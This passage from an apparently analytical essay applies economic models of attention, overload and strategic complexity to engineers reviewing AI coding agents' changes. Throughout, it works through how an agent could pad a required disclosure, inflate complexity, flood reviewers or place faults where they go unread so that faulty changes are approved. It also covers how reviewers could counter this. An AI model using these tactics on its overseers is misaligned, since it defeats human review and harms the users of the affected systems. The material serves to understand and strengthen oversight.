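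If the reviewer can't investigate, the sender aims for full releases. It makes its favourable reports 47% likely to be right, which is just enough for her to release the change fully, and her average payoff is 0.86. If she can investigate at a cost of about 1 per bit, favourable reports would have to be right 59% of the time to get a full release without an investigation, and the sender could send far fewer of them. It does better by aiming for trials, for which 28% is enough. Its reports become less informative, and her average payoff falls to 0.83. That is still more than the 0.81 she would get with no report, but less than the 0.86 she would get if she could promise never to investigate.

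This example depends on specially chosen payoffs, so it shows that the effect is possible but isn't a reason to take away testing tools. It still suggests some caution about adding intermediate options such as "approve for limited release", which give a sender an easier target.

Matysková also considers a test with a fixed price and fixed accuracy, which is closer to what software engineers have. The sender sometimes prefers the engineer to run the test. In that case, the sender gives her just enough encouragement to make the test worth its price, so she gains nothing from running it. She can do better when the test is too expensive for the sender to rely on, because the sender then has to persuade her directly with more information.

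### Whether people adjust their attention to the sender

All these models assume that the reviewer works out the sender's strategy and adjusts how closely she reads. In *Rational inattention in games*, Almog and Martin (2024) tested this with a laboratory game between buyers and sellers. The seller knew the product's value and made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buyer could learn the value only by working through information, which took mental effort.

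The experimenters varied what a seller received if the sale fell through. When this amount was higher, sellers set high prices more often, which gave buyers a stronger reason to check the product's value. Buyers then made fewer mistakes for a product of a given value, which suggests they paid closer attention. The standard model, with a cost per bit of information, could not fully explain this change in behaviour, but another class of rational inattention models could.

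This supports the general idea that people read more carefully when the other side's strategy gives them reason to. It supports the numbers in this section less strongly, because most of them use a cost per bit. The sellers also chose prices rather than what to disclose, so the experiment did not test whether a sender can use detail to cause mistakes.

Less encouragingly, Spurlino, an economist at New York University, found that players in an experimental game almost entirely ignored how much information their opponents were gathering, and attributes this to how hard it is to predict what an opponent knows. When players received correct beliefs about their opponents' behaviour, they responded sensibly. An engineer may likewise fail to work out how an agent selects what to report, but use a measured error rate well if somebody gives her one.

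The analysis depends heavily on the assumption that she knows the rule. In the fixed-cost example, she approves every recommended change because she believes that the agent recommends only half of the faulty ones. If an update makes it recommend all the faulty ones, she approves every change, and her net result drops from zero to a loss of 0.3 per change. She could not detect the difference from any single report. She would have to notice that recommendations had risen from 70 in 100 to 100 in 100, or trace the faults afterwards.

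### When the sender can change the cost of reading

In each of these models, the effort of paying attention depends on the reviewer, and the sender can't change it. A real sender can, by making its report shorter or longer, clearer or more obscure. If the reviewer rejects by default, the agent in the table would want to make its report as easy to read as possible, since it loses approvals whenever the effort increases. If the reviewer approves by default, the agent would want to make the report hard to read.

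The models also assume that information attracts attention. Dall'Ara acknowledges that this may hold only locally, because of information overload and psychological constraints. An engineer might read three informative log files more closely than one, but give up when she receives 200. The models don't cover several senders competing for the same receiver's attention, which Bloedel and Segal listed as work in progress in 2019. An agent that has to make its report worth 0.1 to an engineer with nothing else to read may have to make it worth much more when a dozen other agents' reports compete for the same twenty minutes.

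## Volume and the item that is never read

An agent that has to report a fault can still surround it with other material. This would have no effect in a model where effort is counted per bit of information processed, because the engineer can skip irrelevant files without opening them. In *Attention manipulation and information overload*, Persson (2018) instead models a reader who must first work out what deserves her attention.

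### Choosing what to study

In Persson's model, the reader goes through two stages. In the selection stage she receives cues, short signals such as a title or summary that indicate how promising an item is. Each cue takes some effort to read. In the deliberation stage she studies a few items closely, two in the basic version. Whether she understands them depends on her attention and on how hard the sender works to explain. The senders disclose only true information, and they don't know in advance what she will conclude.

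Suppose the engineer has time to study two proposed changes this week and rejects any she hasn't studied. Studying a change reveals whether it is sound, and she gains 1 by approving a sound one. Ten of the changes are promising, each with a 40% chance of being sound, and the rest are weak, each with a 10% chance. If only the ten promising changes arrive, she studies any two and expects to gain 0.8.

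If 90 weak proposals arrive as well, she has to read summaries to find two promising ones. She reads about 18 on average, at 0.01 each, and her expected gain falls to 0.62. With 320 proposals she would need to read about 58 summaries, which isn't worth the effort, so she reads none, picks two proposals at random and expects to gain about 0.22. Persson calls this information overload. Beyond a certain point, the reader processes fewer cues as more arrive, and she makes worse decisions.

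In the full model, the number of proposals depends on how much it costs to send one. When sending is expensive, only senders with promising proposals bother, so a proposal's arrival is evidence of its quality. As the cost falls, the reader first benefits from more choice, but then weak proposals start to arrive and she is worse off. Each sender ignores the extra searching it causes her, which is why Persson compares overload to pollution. Senders also lose their reason to improve their proposals, because she can no longer tell which ones are better.

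Competition for the reader's attention hurts senders whose changes she would reject unread, but it helps those whose changes she would approve unread, because she is less likely to find a reason to reject them. An agent with a risky change that she would approve by default would therefore benefit from a busy week caused by other agents.

### Padding a required disclosure

A single sender can also create overload deliberately. Suppose an engineer who approves by default is reviewing a change with many aspects, only one of which matters to her decision. The sender would rather not mention that aspect, since doing so could only lead her to reject the change. If a rule requires the sender to disclose it, the sender can comply and add irrelevant cues. Persson proves that as cues take less effort to send, the sender adds more of them and the reader's expected payoff falls. When they take almost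 no effort, the engineer approves the change just as she would have without the rule.

Persson cites a Pew Health Group analysis of checking accounts at the ten largest US banks. The median disclosure statement was 111 pages long, and no bank put the key information about fees on a single page. This fits the model, but it doesn't prove that the banks wanted to hide their fees, because a company might also write at length to protect itself from lawsuits. Persson adds that a firm required to explain its product simply may respond by making the product itself more complex.

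### From 49 items to 50

A small increase in volume can change the reviewer's behaviour completely. Suppose that 60% of changes are now sound, so the engineer approves by default. She gains 1 by approving a sound change, loses 1 by approving a faulty one, and neither gains nor loses by rejecting either. A faulty change contains one fault, which is equally likely to be in any of n items. Checking an item takes effort worth 0.01, and she recognises the fault as soon as she opens the right item.

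If the change is sound, she has to check all n items. If it is faulty, she finds the fault after (n + 1)/2 items on average and stops. The expected effort of a full check is therefore

0.01 × [0.6n + 0.4(n + 1)/2] = 0.01(0.8n + 0.2)

In 40% of cases, a full check prevents a loss of 1, so it is worth 0.4 to her. It is worth doing if n is below 49.75.

| Items | Expected effort of a full check | Her net gain from checking | Faulty changes approved, out of 100 changes |
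|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.390 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.318 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0 |
| 49 | 0.394 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.402 | 0 (she doesn't check) | 40 |

The fiftieth item leaves the engineer only 0.006 worse off, because checking was already barely worthwhile. But the people who use the payments system go from no faulty changes to 40 in every 100. If approval is worth 1 to the sender, expanding a one-item report to 50 items benefits the sender as long as the burden of adding each item is less than about 0.008 on the same scale.

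One might expect her to compromise and check half the items. Checking 25 out of 50 would prevent losses of 0.2 but take effort worth 0.226, which is a worse bargain than checking all 50. In general, her net gain from checking up to k items is

0.4k/n − 0.01[k − 0.2k(k − 1)/n]

This curve bends upwards as k increases, so its highest point is always at one end, where she checks nothing or everything. Each clean item makes it a little more likely that the next one contains the fault. With 49 items, the chance is 0.8% for the first and 1.3% for the last, and a check is worth the effort only if the chance is at least 1%. The first 23 checks aren't worth making on their own, so she starts only because she intends to finish, and she wouldn't start if she expected an interruption after 20 items.

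This all-or-nothing result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that all the items look alike. Suppose there are 100 items and she knows that half of all faults are in one of them, the database script. If she checks only the script, faulty approvals fall from 40 to 20 in every 100 changes. A reliable hint about where to look can therefore help her more than a shorter report.

The number of faults matters too. If every faulty change had faults in two of its 50 items, she would check up to 29 items and approve the change if they were all clean. The chance that the change was faulty would then be about 10%, and she would approve about 7 faulty changes in every 100 she reviewed. She might also stop partway if each check took more effort than the last, or if her time was fixed. With 30 items, each check is worth making on its own, so an engineer with time for only 20 checks would make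 20.

Padding also works only if the engineer can't infer anything about the change from it. If the agent padded only its reports on faulty changes and the engineer knew this, she would reject every change whose report had 50 items. The sender in Persson's model can't pad selectively because it doesn't know whether the relevant facts are good or bad. A coding agent that has seen a test fail does know, so an auditor could check whether its longest reports tend to accompany the changes that later cause problems.

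Padding backfires when the reviewer rejects by default. If 60% of changes were faulty, the engineer would check every change when there were 56 or fewer, and reject them all unread when there were 57 or more.

### Patent examiners with half the time

US patent examiners work under a rule that resembles the engineer's default to approve. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner has to grant the patent unless they can give a reason to reject it. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including the search for earlier inventions that might rule it out.

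Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, measured the effect of giving examiners less time. Each promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets per application by roughly 10% to 15%. From the lowest grade in the study to the highest, the allowance falls from 45.1 to 23.4 hours for patents on artificial intelligence, and from 19.7 to 10.2 hours for compound tools.

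The study covered nearly 1.2 million applications and about 9,000 examiners, and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners don't simply receive easier ones. An examiner's grant rate rose by 19 percentage points from the lowest grade to the highest, or by 10 points after adjusting for years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%.

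The additional patents also appear to be weaker. Frakes and Wasserman looked at US patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. On average, 44% succeeded at both foreign offices. Patents that examiners granted while at the highest grade were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both than those granted at the lowest. Promoted examiners also cited obviousness less often as a reason for rejection. Obviousness takes especially long to establish because the examiner may have to combine several earlier documents.

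Reduced supervision could also explain the higher grant rates, because examiners gain more authority to sign off their own decisions at the top two steps. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision, and then tended to fall as examiners spent longer in the same grade. This pattern fits examiners gradually adapting to a tighter time limit better than it fits a lasting loss of supervision. In a later working paper on patents for secondary features of drugs, Frakes and Wasserman again conclude that current time limits lead examiners to issue low-quality patents.

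Hours per application varied in the study, but for an examiner with a fixed working week, halving them is equivalent to doubling the number of applications. The study is therefore good evidence that volume pushes reviewers towards their default. Grant rates rose step by step, so it doesn't show a sudden collapse like the one between 49 and 50 items. That isn't surprising, because examiners differ, applications differ in size, and experienced examiners have some idea of where to search first. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the lowest grade's hours would reduce the overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year.

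### Flooding and congestion

Patent examiners can run short of time without anyone flooding the office on purpose. In both of Persson's results, the reader faces too much material, but for different reasons. Congestion occurs when many senders each add something they want people to read, while deliberate flooding occurs when a sender adds material to keep the reader from finding something. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists possible failures of systems with many AI agents, including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. That could happen without any agent trying to hide anything.

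On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model, covering 372 problems. The company said its aim was "to push the frontier of human knowledge", according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count 14 more that needed repairs, and they describe such repairs as normal in frontier mathematics.

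Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing power. Reading one may take specialist time worth far more. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had complete machine-checkable proofs for 300 of the manuscripts, or about 42%. That left more than 400 for people to check by other means. If each took one working week, a single specialist would need over eight years to check them all.

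This looks like congestion. Mathematicians don't normally rely on a proof that nobody has checked, so their default is to reject, and OpenAI gains nothing if a good proof goes unread. Choosing what to read is also easier than in Persson's model, because mathematicians already know which problems matter most to them. But choosing manuscripts by importance alone is risky. A reader who picked one of the two dependent papers could have checked everything new in it and still missed the sign error.

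Leaving a report of a security flaw unread can be dangerous, because the program stays as it is by default and the flaw remains. Suppose AI tools send the maintainer of a widely used program 50 accurate reports of flaws each week, and she can deal with ten. The backlog grows by 40 a week even though the reports are honest and meant to be read. If one report in 50 describes a flaw that attackers could easily exploit, and nothing distinguishes it from the others, there is an 80% chance that she won't get to it in the week it arrives.

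Better screening doesn't necessarily offset higher volume. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while its error rate halves. If the agency used to wrongly approve 2% of 1,000 applications, it made 20 harmful approvals. With 3,000 applications and an error rate of 1%, it makes 30. The agency would have to cut its error rate to a third of the original level to keep the number at 20.

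The arithmetic is right, but whether the agency is doing worse depends on what it reviews. It may also be approving three times as many useful products, and their benefits could outweigh ten more mistakes. Naito argues that the absolute number of failures is what matters, but only in areas where errors can cause severe or irreversible harm. The example also assumes that the error rate can halve while the load triples. With the same staff, each application would get a third of the time, and Frakes and Wasserman's results suggest that this would raise the error rate. Better tools would have to offset that increase before they reduced errors.

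Naito expresses the limit on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L is the review time each one needs and C is the total time available. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has calibrated the formula for a real institution. In one actual jump in volume, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting.

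Slowing the growth in submissions delays congestion for longer than a one-off increase in staff, so Naito recommends limiting how many each verified person can submit. Persson also concludes that a reader may benefit from restricting access to her attention, even though this leaves her fewer options. Such a limit works better against congestion than against padding, because a sender can still put 50 items in one submission. It may even encourage padding, since senders who can submit less often have a reason to include more each time.

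## Complexity and the reviewer's default

Limiting how many items a sender can submit doesn't make any single item easier to understand. *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) studies when a sender gains from making a report more complex. It finds that a reviewer who rejects by default gets reports that are simpler than they would naturally be, while one who approves by default may get needlessly complex reports, even on sound changes.

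### What the sender and the reviewer choose

The model has two types of product, which here are sound and faulty changes. The sender knows which type it has, but the reviewer knows only the share of each. The sender chooses how complex to make its report, or doesn't submit the change. Sound changes have a natural level of complexity, the one a sender would choose if there were no faulty changes and no approval were needed. Moving away from that level takes work, because a simpler report needs a clearer explanation and a more complex one still has to be coherent.

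The reviewer sees how complex the report is and then decides how well to understand it. The more complex it is, the less understanding she settles for, though she doesn't necessarily work less. She may spend an hour on a complex report and still understand it less well than a simple one that took her ten minutes. (Jargon can also impress readers as a sign of expertise, but to this reviewer it is only an obstacle.)

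Reading leaves her with an overall impression, which the model treats as a number that tends to be higher for sound changes. The better she understands the report, the further apart her impressions of sound and faulty changes are. She approves the change if her impression is above a cutoff s, which solves

[p / (1 − p)] × λ(s) = L₁ / L₂

Here p is the share of changes that are sound, and λ(s) is the probability that a sound change gives the impression s, divided by the probability that a faulty one does. L₁ is the loss from approving a faulty change, and L₂ is the loss from rejecting a sound one.

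By default, she approves unread changes if (1 − p) × L₁ is less than p × L₂, and otherwise rejects them. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, she approves when more than 50% of changes are sound, as before. If rejecting a sound change does twice as much harm as approving a faulty one, she approves even when only 40% are sound. Perez-Richet and Prady call the two defaults "validation bias" and "rejection bias", but neither is a psychological bias.

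### Why sound and faulty changes look equally complex

In this model, senders with sound changes can't distinguish themselves by writing simpler reports. If only sound changes came with simple reports, the engineer would approve every change that had one without reading the report, and senders with faulty changes would start to write simple reports too. This assumes that if a sender with a sound change would accept a given level of complexity in return for certain approval, a sender with a faulty change would too. That seems realistic for a language model, which can easily write in almost any style.

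Both types of sender therefore choose the same complexity, but the model allows many such shared levels. If the reviewer treats any departure from the shared level as a sign of a fault, no sender has a reason to deviate. There is even an equilibrium in which nobody submits anything.

Perez-Richet and Prady select the level of complexity that is best for senders with sound changes. Suppose every report has 20 technical terms, but senders with sound changes would do better if every report had five. A reviewer who receives a report with five terms should conclude that it probably comes from a sender with a sound change, since that sender would gain from the switch. Senders with faulty changes then have to use five terms too, or they will stand out. Umbhauer formalised this kind of reasoning in 1994. The more common selection rules don't settle which level to select, because both types of sender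 want the reviewer to lower her cutoff, but only those with sound changes want her to read carefully.

Without the selection rule, a reviewer who approves by default might get very simple reports or very complex ones, depending on what everyone expects. The rule is demanding, though, because she has to work out who would gain from a departure she has never seen.

### How complexity moves the cutoff

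Complexity affects a sound change's chance of approval in two ways. The reviewer understands the report less well, so she is less likely to recognise that the change is sound. She also relies more on her default, which moves her cutoff for approval. If she rejects by default, the cutoff rises. Both effects then hurt the sender, so it simplifies its report. If she approves by default, the cutoff falls, and the lower cutoff may help a sound change more than the poorer understanding hurts it.

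Suppose her impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on d for sound changes and on −d for faulty ones. The number d measures how well she can tell them apart, or her discriminating power. With equal numbers of sound and faulty changes, she would decide correctly 73% of the time if d were 0.6, and 62% of the time if it were 0.3. When both mistakes are equally harmful, her cutoff is

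s = ln((1 − p) / p) / 2d

If 70% of changes are sound, halving d from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the cutoff from −0.71 to −1.41, so a change must make a much worse impression on her before she rejects it. If the cutoff had stayed the same, her poorer understanding would have reduced approvals of sound changes from 90% to 84%, but with the lower cutoff she approves 96% of them. Her approvals of faulty changes rise from 54% to 87%.

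| Share of changes that are sound | Discriminating power d | Sound changes approved | Faulty changes approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6 | 90% | 54% | 77% |
| 70% | 0.3 | 96% | 87% | 71% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 46% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 0.3 | 13% | 4% | 71% |

The reviewer's accuracy falls by the same amount whatever her default, and at 71% it is barely better than the 70% she would achieve without reading anything. But a sender wants her to make more mistakes only if the extra mistakes are approvals.

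Senders with sound changes don't always prefer a confused reviewer. When 70% of changes are sound, the reviewer approves 96% of the sound ones at a d of 0.3, a low of 90% at about 0.65, and 96% again at 1.41. Apart from the work of writing the report, a sender with a sound change would be equally satisfied with a d of 0.3 or 1.41. The difference is large for everyone else, because the reviewer approves 87% of faulty changes at 0.3 and only 13% at 1.41.

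This also explains why Perez-Richet and Prady can guarantee inflated complexity for a reviewer who approves by default only if her discriminating power stays below that low point of 0.65, however hard she tries. (They also assume that simplifying a report below its natural level always takes work, and that approval is valuable enough for both types of sender to submit their changes.) The low point rises with her optimism, from about 0.45 if 60% of changes are sound to about 1.05 if 90% are. As agents improve, inflated complexity becomes harder to rule out, unless reviewers also get better at telling sound changes from faulty ones.

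If adding complexity takes no work, the results become more extreme. A reviewer who rejects by default gets the simplest possible report, and one who approves by default gets the most complex. An AI agent that can add a layer of abstraction to its code in seconds is probably close to this case.

The agent can complicate the description of a change or the change itself, for example by splitting one function into six that depend on one another. Complicating the change itself is sometimes called complexification. The model treats the two alike, but they differ in practice because a clearer description can't make the code simpler. The model also assumes that more effort always brings more understanding, which may not be true for arguments whose flaw nobody can find.

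### Who loses from complexity

More complex reports always leave the reviewer worse off, but other people may weigh her mistakes differently. Perez-Richet and Prady prove that complexity also harms society if the reviewer approves by default and society is more inclined than she is to reject. The payments system fits these conditions, because customers suffer from a faulty change while the engineer may mainly want to clear her queue. In the example where 70% of changes are sound, halving her discriminating power increases faulty approvals from 16 to 26 per 100 changes.

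Complexity also reduces the number of sound changes the reviewer rejects, from about 7 to 3 per 100. Someone who thought rejecting a sound change was more than about 2.7 times as harmful as approving a faulty one would therefore prefer the complex reports. This might be the case for urgent security fixes, if every rejected fix leaves a known flaw open to attack. Complex reports do make an overly strict reviewer more lenient, but a company would do better to tell her to reject fewer fixes and let her keep reading clear reports.

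### Why a complex report may describe a sound change

Perez-Richet and Prady take the share of sound changes as given. In *The Good, the Bad and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2021), the designer of a product chooses both its quality and its complexity. If the reader accepts the product, the designer earns more from a bad one than from a good one, perhaps because bad products are cheaper to make. The reader sees how hard the product is to understand, but can't tell how much of the difficulty the designer added. For example, a change to a payments system may be complex because an agent made it so or because tax rules are complex.

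Suppose that 70% of changes are sound and the engineer misreads 20% of reports. An unfavourable reading lowers her belief that the change is sound to 37%, so she rejects it. She therefore approves 80% of sound changes and 20% of faulty ones. If more complex reports raise her misreading rate to 31%, an unfavourable reading lowers her belief only to 51%, so she approves every change. Even a sender with a sound change therefore benefits from writing a report that is harder to understand, because removing the risk of a mistaken rejection raises the change's chance of approval from 80% to 100%.

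The reverse can happen if only 30% of changes are sound. If the reviewer misreads 31% of reports, even a favourable reading leaves her less than 50% confident that the change is sound, so she rejects everything, but if she misreads only 20%, a favourable reading convinces her. A sender with a faulty change may therefore simplify its report so that she keeps reading, since she then has a 20% chance of mistaking the change for a sound one.

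Asriyan and colleagues find that complexity is a sign of poor quality only when the reader is neither very optimistic nor very pessimistic. All designers give very optimistic readers complex reports and very pessimistic readers simple ones. For readers in between, designers of good products simplify their reports because they want readers to rely on them, while designers of bad products make theirs complex.

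Complexity can also increase whether the work gets better or worse. If the engineer urgently needs a change, she accepts it on weaker evidence, so the designer offers worse and more complex work. If the designer's aims move much closer to hers, its work improves, she trusts it more, and it has more reason to add complexity to avoid a mistaken rejection. An auditor who sees an agent's reports become more complex after an update therefore can't conclude from this alone that its work has become worse.

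In this model, more competition among designers makes products better and simpler, because the reader can reject one product and look for another. Asriyan and colleagues point out that models of price obfuscation usually predict the opposite, because sellers in those models use complexity to make comparison shopping harder. Which prediction fits AI agents better probably depends on whether the engineer considers the agents' changes one at a time or side by side. Asriyan and colleagues suggest how their results might explain trends in bank products and Italian legislation, but they don't test the results on new data.

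### The argument that scepticism forces simplicity

Malenko (2018), in *Strategic Complexity*, a conference discussion of an earlier draft of that paper, objects that readers can often see how complex something is. Voters can find out how many pages a bill has, and investors can count the conditions in a contract. A designer with a good product could then stand out by being transparent, because a designer with a bad product would lose more if readers understood it.

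This is a version of a well-known argument in economics, which originally concerned firms that withhold information. Applied to complexity, it has five premises:

1. The sender knows the quality of its work and can't lie about it.
2. It can write a simple report about work of any quality, at no cost.
3. The reader understands a simple report perfectly and without effort.
4. She can see when a report is more complex than it needed to be.
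5. She knows that the sender wants to look as good as possible, and she takes this into account.

Suppose that quality runs from 1 to 10, with every value equally common, and that complex reports are unreadable. If all reports were complex, the reader would assume an average quality of 5.5, so senders with a 6 or higher would do better to write simply. The remaining complex reports would then average 3, so senders with a 4 or 5 would also switch. That would lower the average to 2, and senders with a 3 would switch, followed by those with a 2. Only senders with a 1 have no reason to write simply, so the reader knows that any complex report describes a 1.

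Asriyan and colleagues confirm that the argument works in their model if simplifying a product, and nothing else, lets the reader see its quality without effort. Designers then make only good products and keep them simple. Their other results depend on assuming instead that even a simplified product may be hard to understand.

In Perez-Richet and Prady's model, the reviewer can see perfectly how complex each report is, as Malenko's objection requires. Complexity still doesn't separate sound changes from faulty ones, because even simple reports take effort to read. If simplicity proved that a change was sound, she would stop reading simple reports and faulty changes with simple reports would get through, so simplicity can identify sound changes only if someone checks the simple reports.

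The argument also weakens when complexity can have an innocent cause. In De Clippel and Rozen's model, a sender chooses between a clear and an obscure message, but the choice takes effect only with a certain probability. An obscure message might therefore be an accident, so a fully rational reader can't treat it as proof of bad news, and senders obscure their messages in equilibrium. Similarly, when some of a coding agent's tasks are difficult, its output may be complex for that reason alone.

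### Hiding a number in a sum

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested how readers respond to complexity in a laboratory game that came close to satisfying the other premises. In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired participants at random and made one the sender and the other the reader. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10, with each value equally likely, and chose a report length from 1 to 20. The computer then generated that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. The reader had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without a calculator or scratch paper. Readers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher.

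Every report was therefore true, and a sender could reveal the secret number at no cost by choosing a length of 1. Senders had no innocent reason to make a report complex, and both players knew the rules and each other's payoffs. If readers had been sceptical enough, only senders whose secret number was 1 would have had any reason to write long reports.

| Secret number | Reports with 15 to 20 numbers | Reports with 1 to 5 numbers | Average guess |
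|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 72% | 12% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 62% | 19% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 49% | 28% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 25% | 46% | 6.0 |
| 7 | 20% | 58% | 6.9 |
| 8 | 14% | 71% | 7.7 |
| 9 | 13% | 73% | 8.6 |
| 10 | 9% | 80% | 9.6 |

Senders mostly hid low numbers and revealed high ones, but they also hid 39% of the 5s and a quarter of the 6s. Hiding worked for low and middling numbers. When a report contained 20 numbers, the secret number averaged 3.5, but guesses averaged 4.1. Part of this gap comes from the time limit. Readers ran out of time on about 10% of these reports, and the computer then guessed at random. Without those cases, the overestimate falls from 0.66 to 0.48.

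Jin and colleagues looked for evidence of two explanations. The first is that naive readers don't realise that senders use long reports to hide low numbers. After the game, 12.6% of the 294 participants overestimated the average secret number behind the longest reports. The second is that overconfident readers trust their own arithmetic too much. Of the 160 participants who took a test with four sums of 20 numbers each, 33.8% overestimated how many they had answered correctly.

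Overconfidence seems to matter more than naivety. Most participants were suspicious of long reports, if anything too suspicious. After the game, they believed on average that the number hidden in the longest reports was 2.5, when the true average was 3.6. Yet during the game they had guessed an average of 4.2 for the same reports. A statistical model of their guesses also fitted much better when Jin and colleagues added overconfidence than when they added naivety.

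Someone who hurriedly adds up a long report and gets 7 should doubt the result. Only 5% of reports with 15 or more numbers added up to 7, while 56% added up to 1, 2 or 3, so the reader may well have made an arithmetic mistake. An overconfident reader guesses 7 anyway. Telling reviewers that complex reports are often bad news may not help much either, because overconfident reviewers may still trust their own reading. Jin and colleagues gave 70 participants a second test and told them how often each answer had come up in the long reports from their own session. When the answer was 1, participants overestimated it by 0.95 on average, compared with 1.33 during the game. The sample was too small to show whether the information had made a difference.

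Participants saw the secret number, the report length and the guess after every round, but this feedback didn't end complex reports. The average error on long reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Over the same period, senders learned when hiding was worthwhile. Those with a 1 lengthened their reports from 14.5 to 16 numbers on average, while those with a 10 cut theirs from 5.8 to 2.5. In an earlier experiment by the same economists, where senders could either reveal a number or stay silent, repeated feedback had led participants towards full disclosure. Readers may learn more easily from silence because it doesn't give them a sum to trust.

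The game doesn't test the main result of Perez-Richet and Prady's model, since readers guessed a number and had no default to approve or reject. Senders of good and bad news also chose different levels of complexity, whereas the model predicts they would choose the same level. This may be because a one-number report took almost no effort to read, so a sender with a low number gained nothing by sending one too.

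Adding up 20 small numbers is much easier than judging whether a change to a payments system is safe. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people overestimate their performance more on harder tasks, so overconfidence might be a bigger problem in code review. They also expect overconfident readers to undervalue a calculator that would add the numbers for them. Engineers who trust their own reading too much might similarly undervalue testing tools.

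### Complexity used to inform

Complexity makes reports harder to understand, but a technical report can also contain information that a simple one has to leave out. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) models company managers who can use complexity either to obscure information or to convey it.

Suppose 60% of the engineers who might review a change are specialists. Every engineer can understand a plain summary, but it omits so much that they can judge the change from it only 40% of the time. Specialists can always judge the change from a full technical account, but the others learn nothing from it, so it informs 60% of reviewers. An obfuscated account looks just as technical to non-specialists but contains mostly irrelevant detail. If specialists can extract the truth from it 30% of the time, it informs 18% of reviewers.

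A sender with very good news wants as many people as possible to understand it and gives the full technical account. A sender with very bad news deliberately makes its report hard to understand, and one with news in between gives a plain summary. Complex reports therefore come from senders with the best and the worst news. Specialists can tell the two kinds of report apart, but other reviewers know only that the report is complex.

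Aghamolla and Smith also assume that some managers can't choose the form of their report, for example because regulations dictate it. A reader therefore can't assume the worst about a complex report, because the manager may not have chosen to make it complex. If every manager could choose, readers' scepticism would again expose them all.

Under these conditions, there is always an equilibrium in which senders use the plain summary only for moderately bad news. They want a muted reaction, but they don't want specialists to catch them obfuscating. Readers therefore lower their opinion on average when they see a plain summary, and raise it when they see a complex report. If complex reports and plain summaries inform similar numbers of people, there can also be an equilibrium in which plain summaries are good news.

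The pattern changes if specialists are scarce. If only 30% of the engineers were specialists, the plain summary would inform more people than the technical account. Senders with good news would then write plainly, and complexity would usually be a bad sign. The same complex report should therefore worry a team of generalists more than a team of specialists.

Aghamolla and Smith tested this prediction on 203,749 quarterly reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2019. They measured each company's news by how its share price moved, relative to expectations, over the three days around its earnings announcement. Companies with very good or very bad news filed more complex reports than those in between. The pattern was stronger among companies with more institutional investors, who are presumably more sophisticated. It also remained after they controlled for the complexity of financial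 analysts' questions, a sign of how complicated the business was.

However, the differences are very small. When Aghamolla and Smith sorted the reports into ten groups by share-price movement, average scores on the Fog index, which combines sentence length and word length, stayed between about 19.5 and 19.7. No reader would notice that difference in a single report. The index also doesn't separate useful technical detail from irrelevant detail, so the data can't confirm that companies with good news were informing investors while those with bad news were confusing them. Aghamolla and Smith describe the analysis as exploratory.

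They also show that preventing deliberate obfuscation would leave readers better informed in two ways. Senders with bad news could no longer confuse readers on purpose, and senders with good news would use technical accounts more often, because non-specialists would be less suspicious of them. Banning all complex reports, however, could leave fewer reviewers informed. In the example with 60% specialists, a ban would replace a technical account that informs 60% of reviewers with a plain summary that informs 40%.

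## Order, placement and salience

A sender can influence what the engineer notices by choosing the order of the items, without changing their number or difficulty. The order matters only if she might stop before the end, in which case a fault on the last page is less likely to get the change rejected than the same fault on the first.

### Why position matters

The engineer may stop early because she has decided that further checking isn't worth the effort. If she thinks an item is worth checking only when it has more than a 1% chance of containing the fault, she will skip a 0.5% item at the top of the list and read a 3% item at the bottom. Position affects her choice only if she can infer something about the item from it, or if later items take more effort to reach. If she learned that the agent tended to list faults last, she would start at the end.

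She may instead read from the top out of habit. The habit is sensible as long as the agent lists the most important items first, so an observer can't easily tell it from a reasoned choice. It becomes noticeable when the agent stops ordering items by importance and she keeps reading from the top.

A salient item, such as a red or unusual one, draws a reviewer's eye wherever it is. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz add that boredom and curiosity influence attention by changing how appealing it is to stay with something. A run of dull items might therefore make a reviewer stop sooner than she intended.

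### Twenty items and time for five

Suppose a report has 20 items, one of which contains a fault, and the engineer has time to read five. She recognises the fault if she reads that item, and otherwise approves the change. If she always reads the first five, an agent that knows this can put the fault sixth or later, and she will never catch it. If she picks five at random after the agent has fixed the order, she catches it 25% of the time, wherever the agent put it.

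If a reviewer can read only five of 20 items, no method of choosing them can guarantee more than a 25% chance of reading the faulty one. Her chances of reading each item must add up to five, so at least one item has a chance of 25% or less, and an agent with access to her method can put the fault there. A 25% chance is poor protection against a single faulty change, but over ten faulty changes she has a 94% chance of catching at least one, which would give the company a reason to examine the others.

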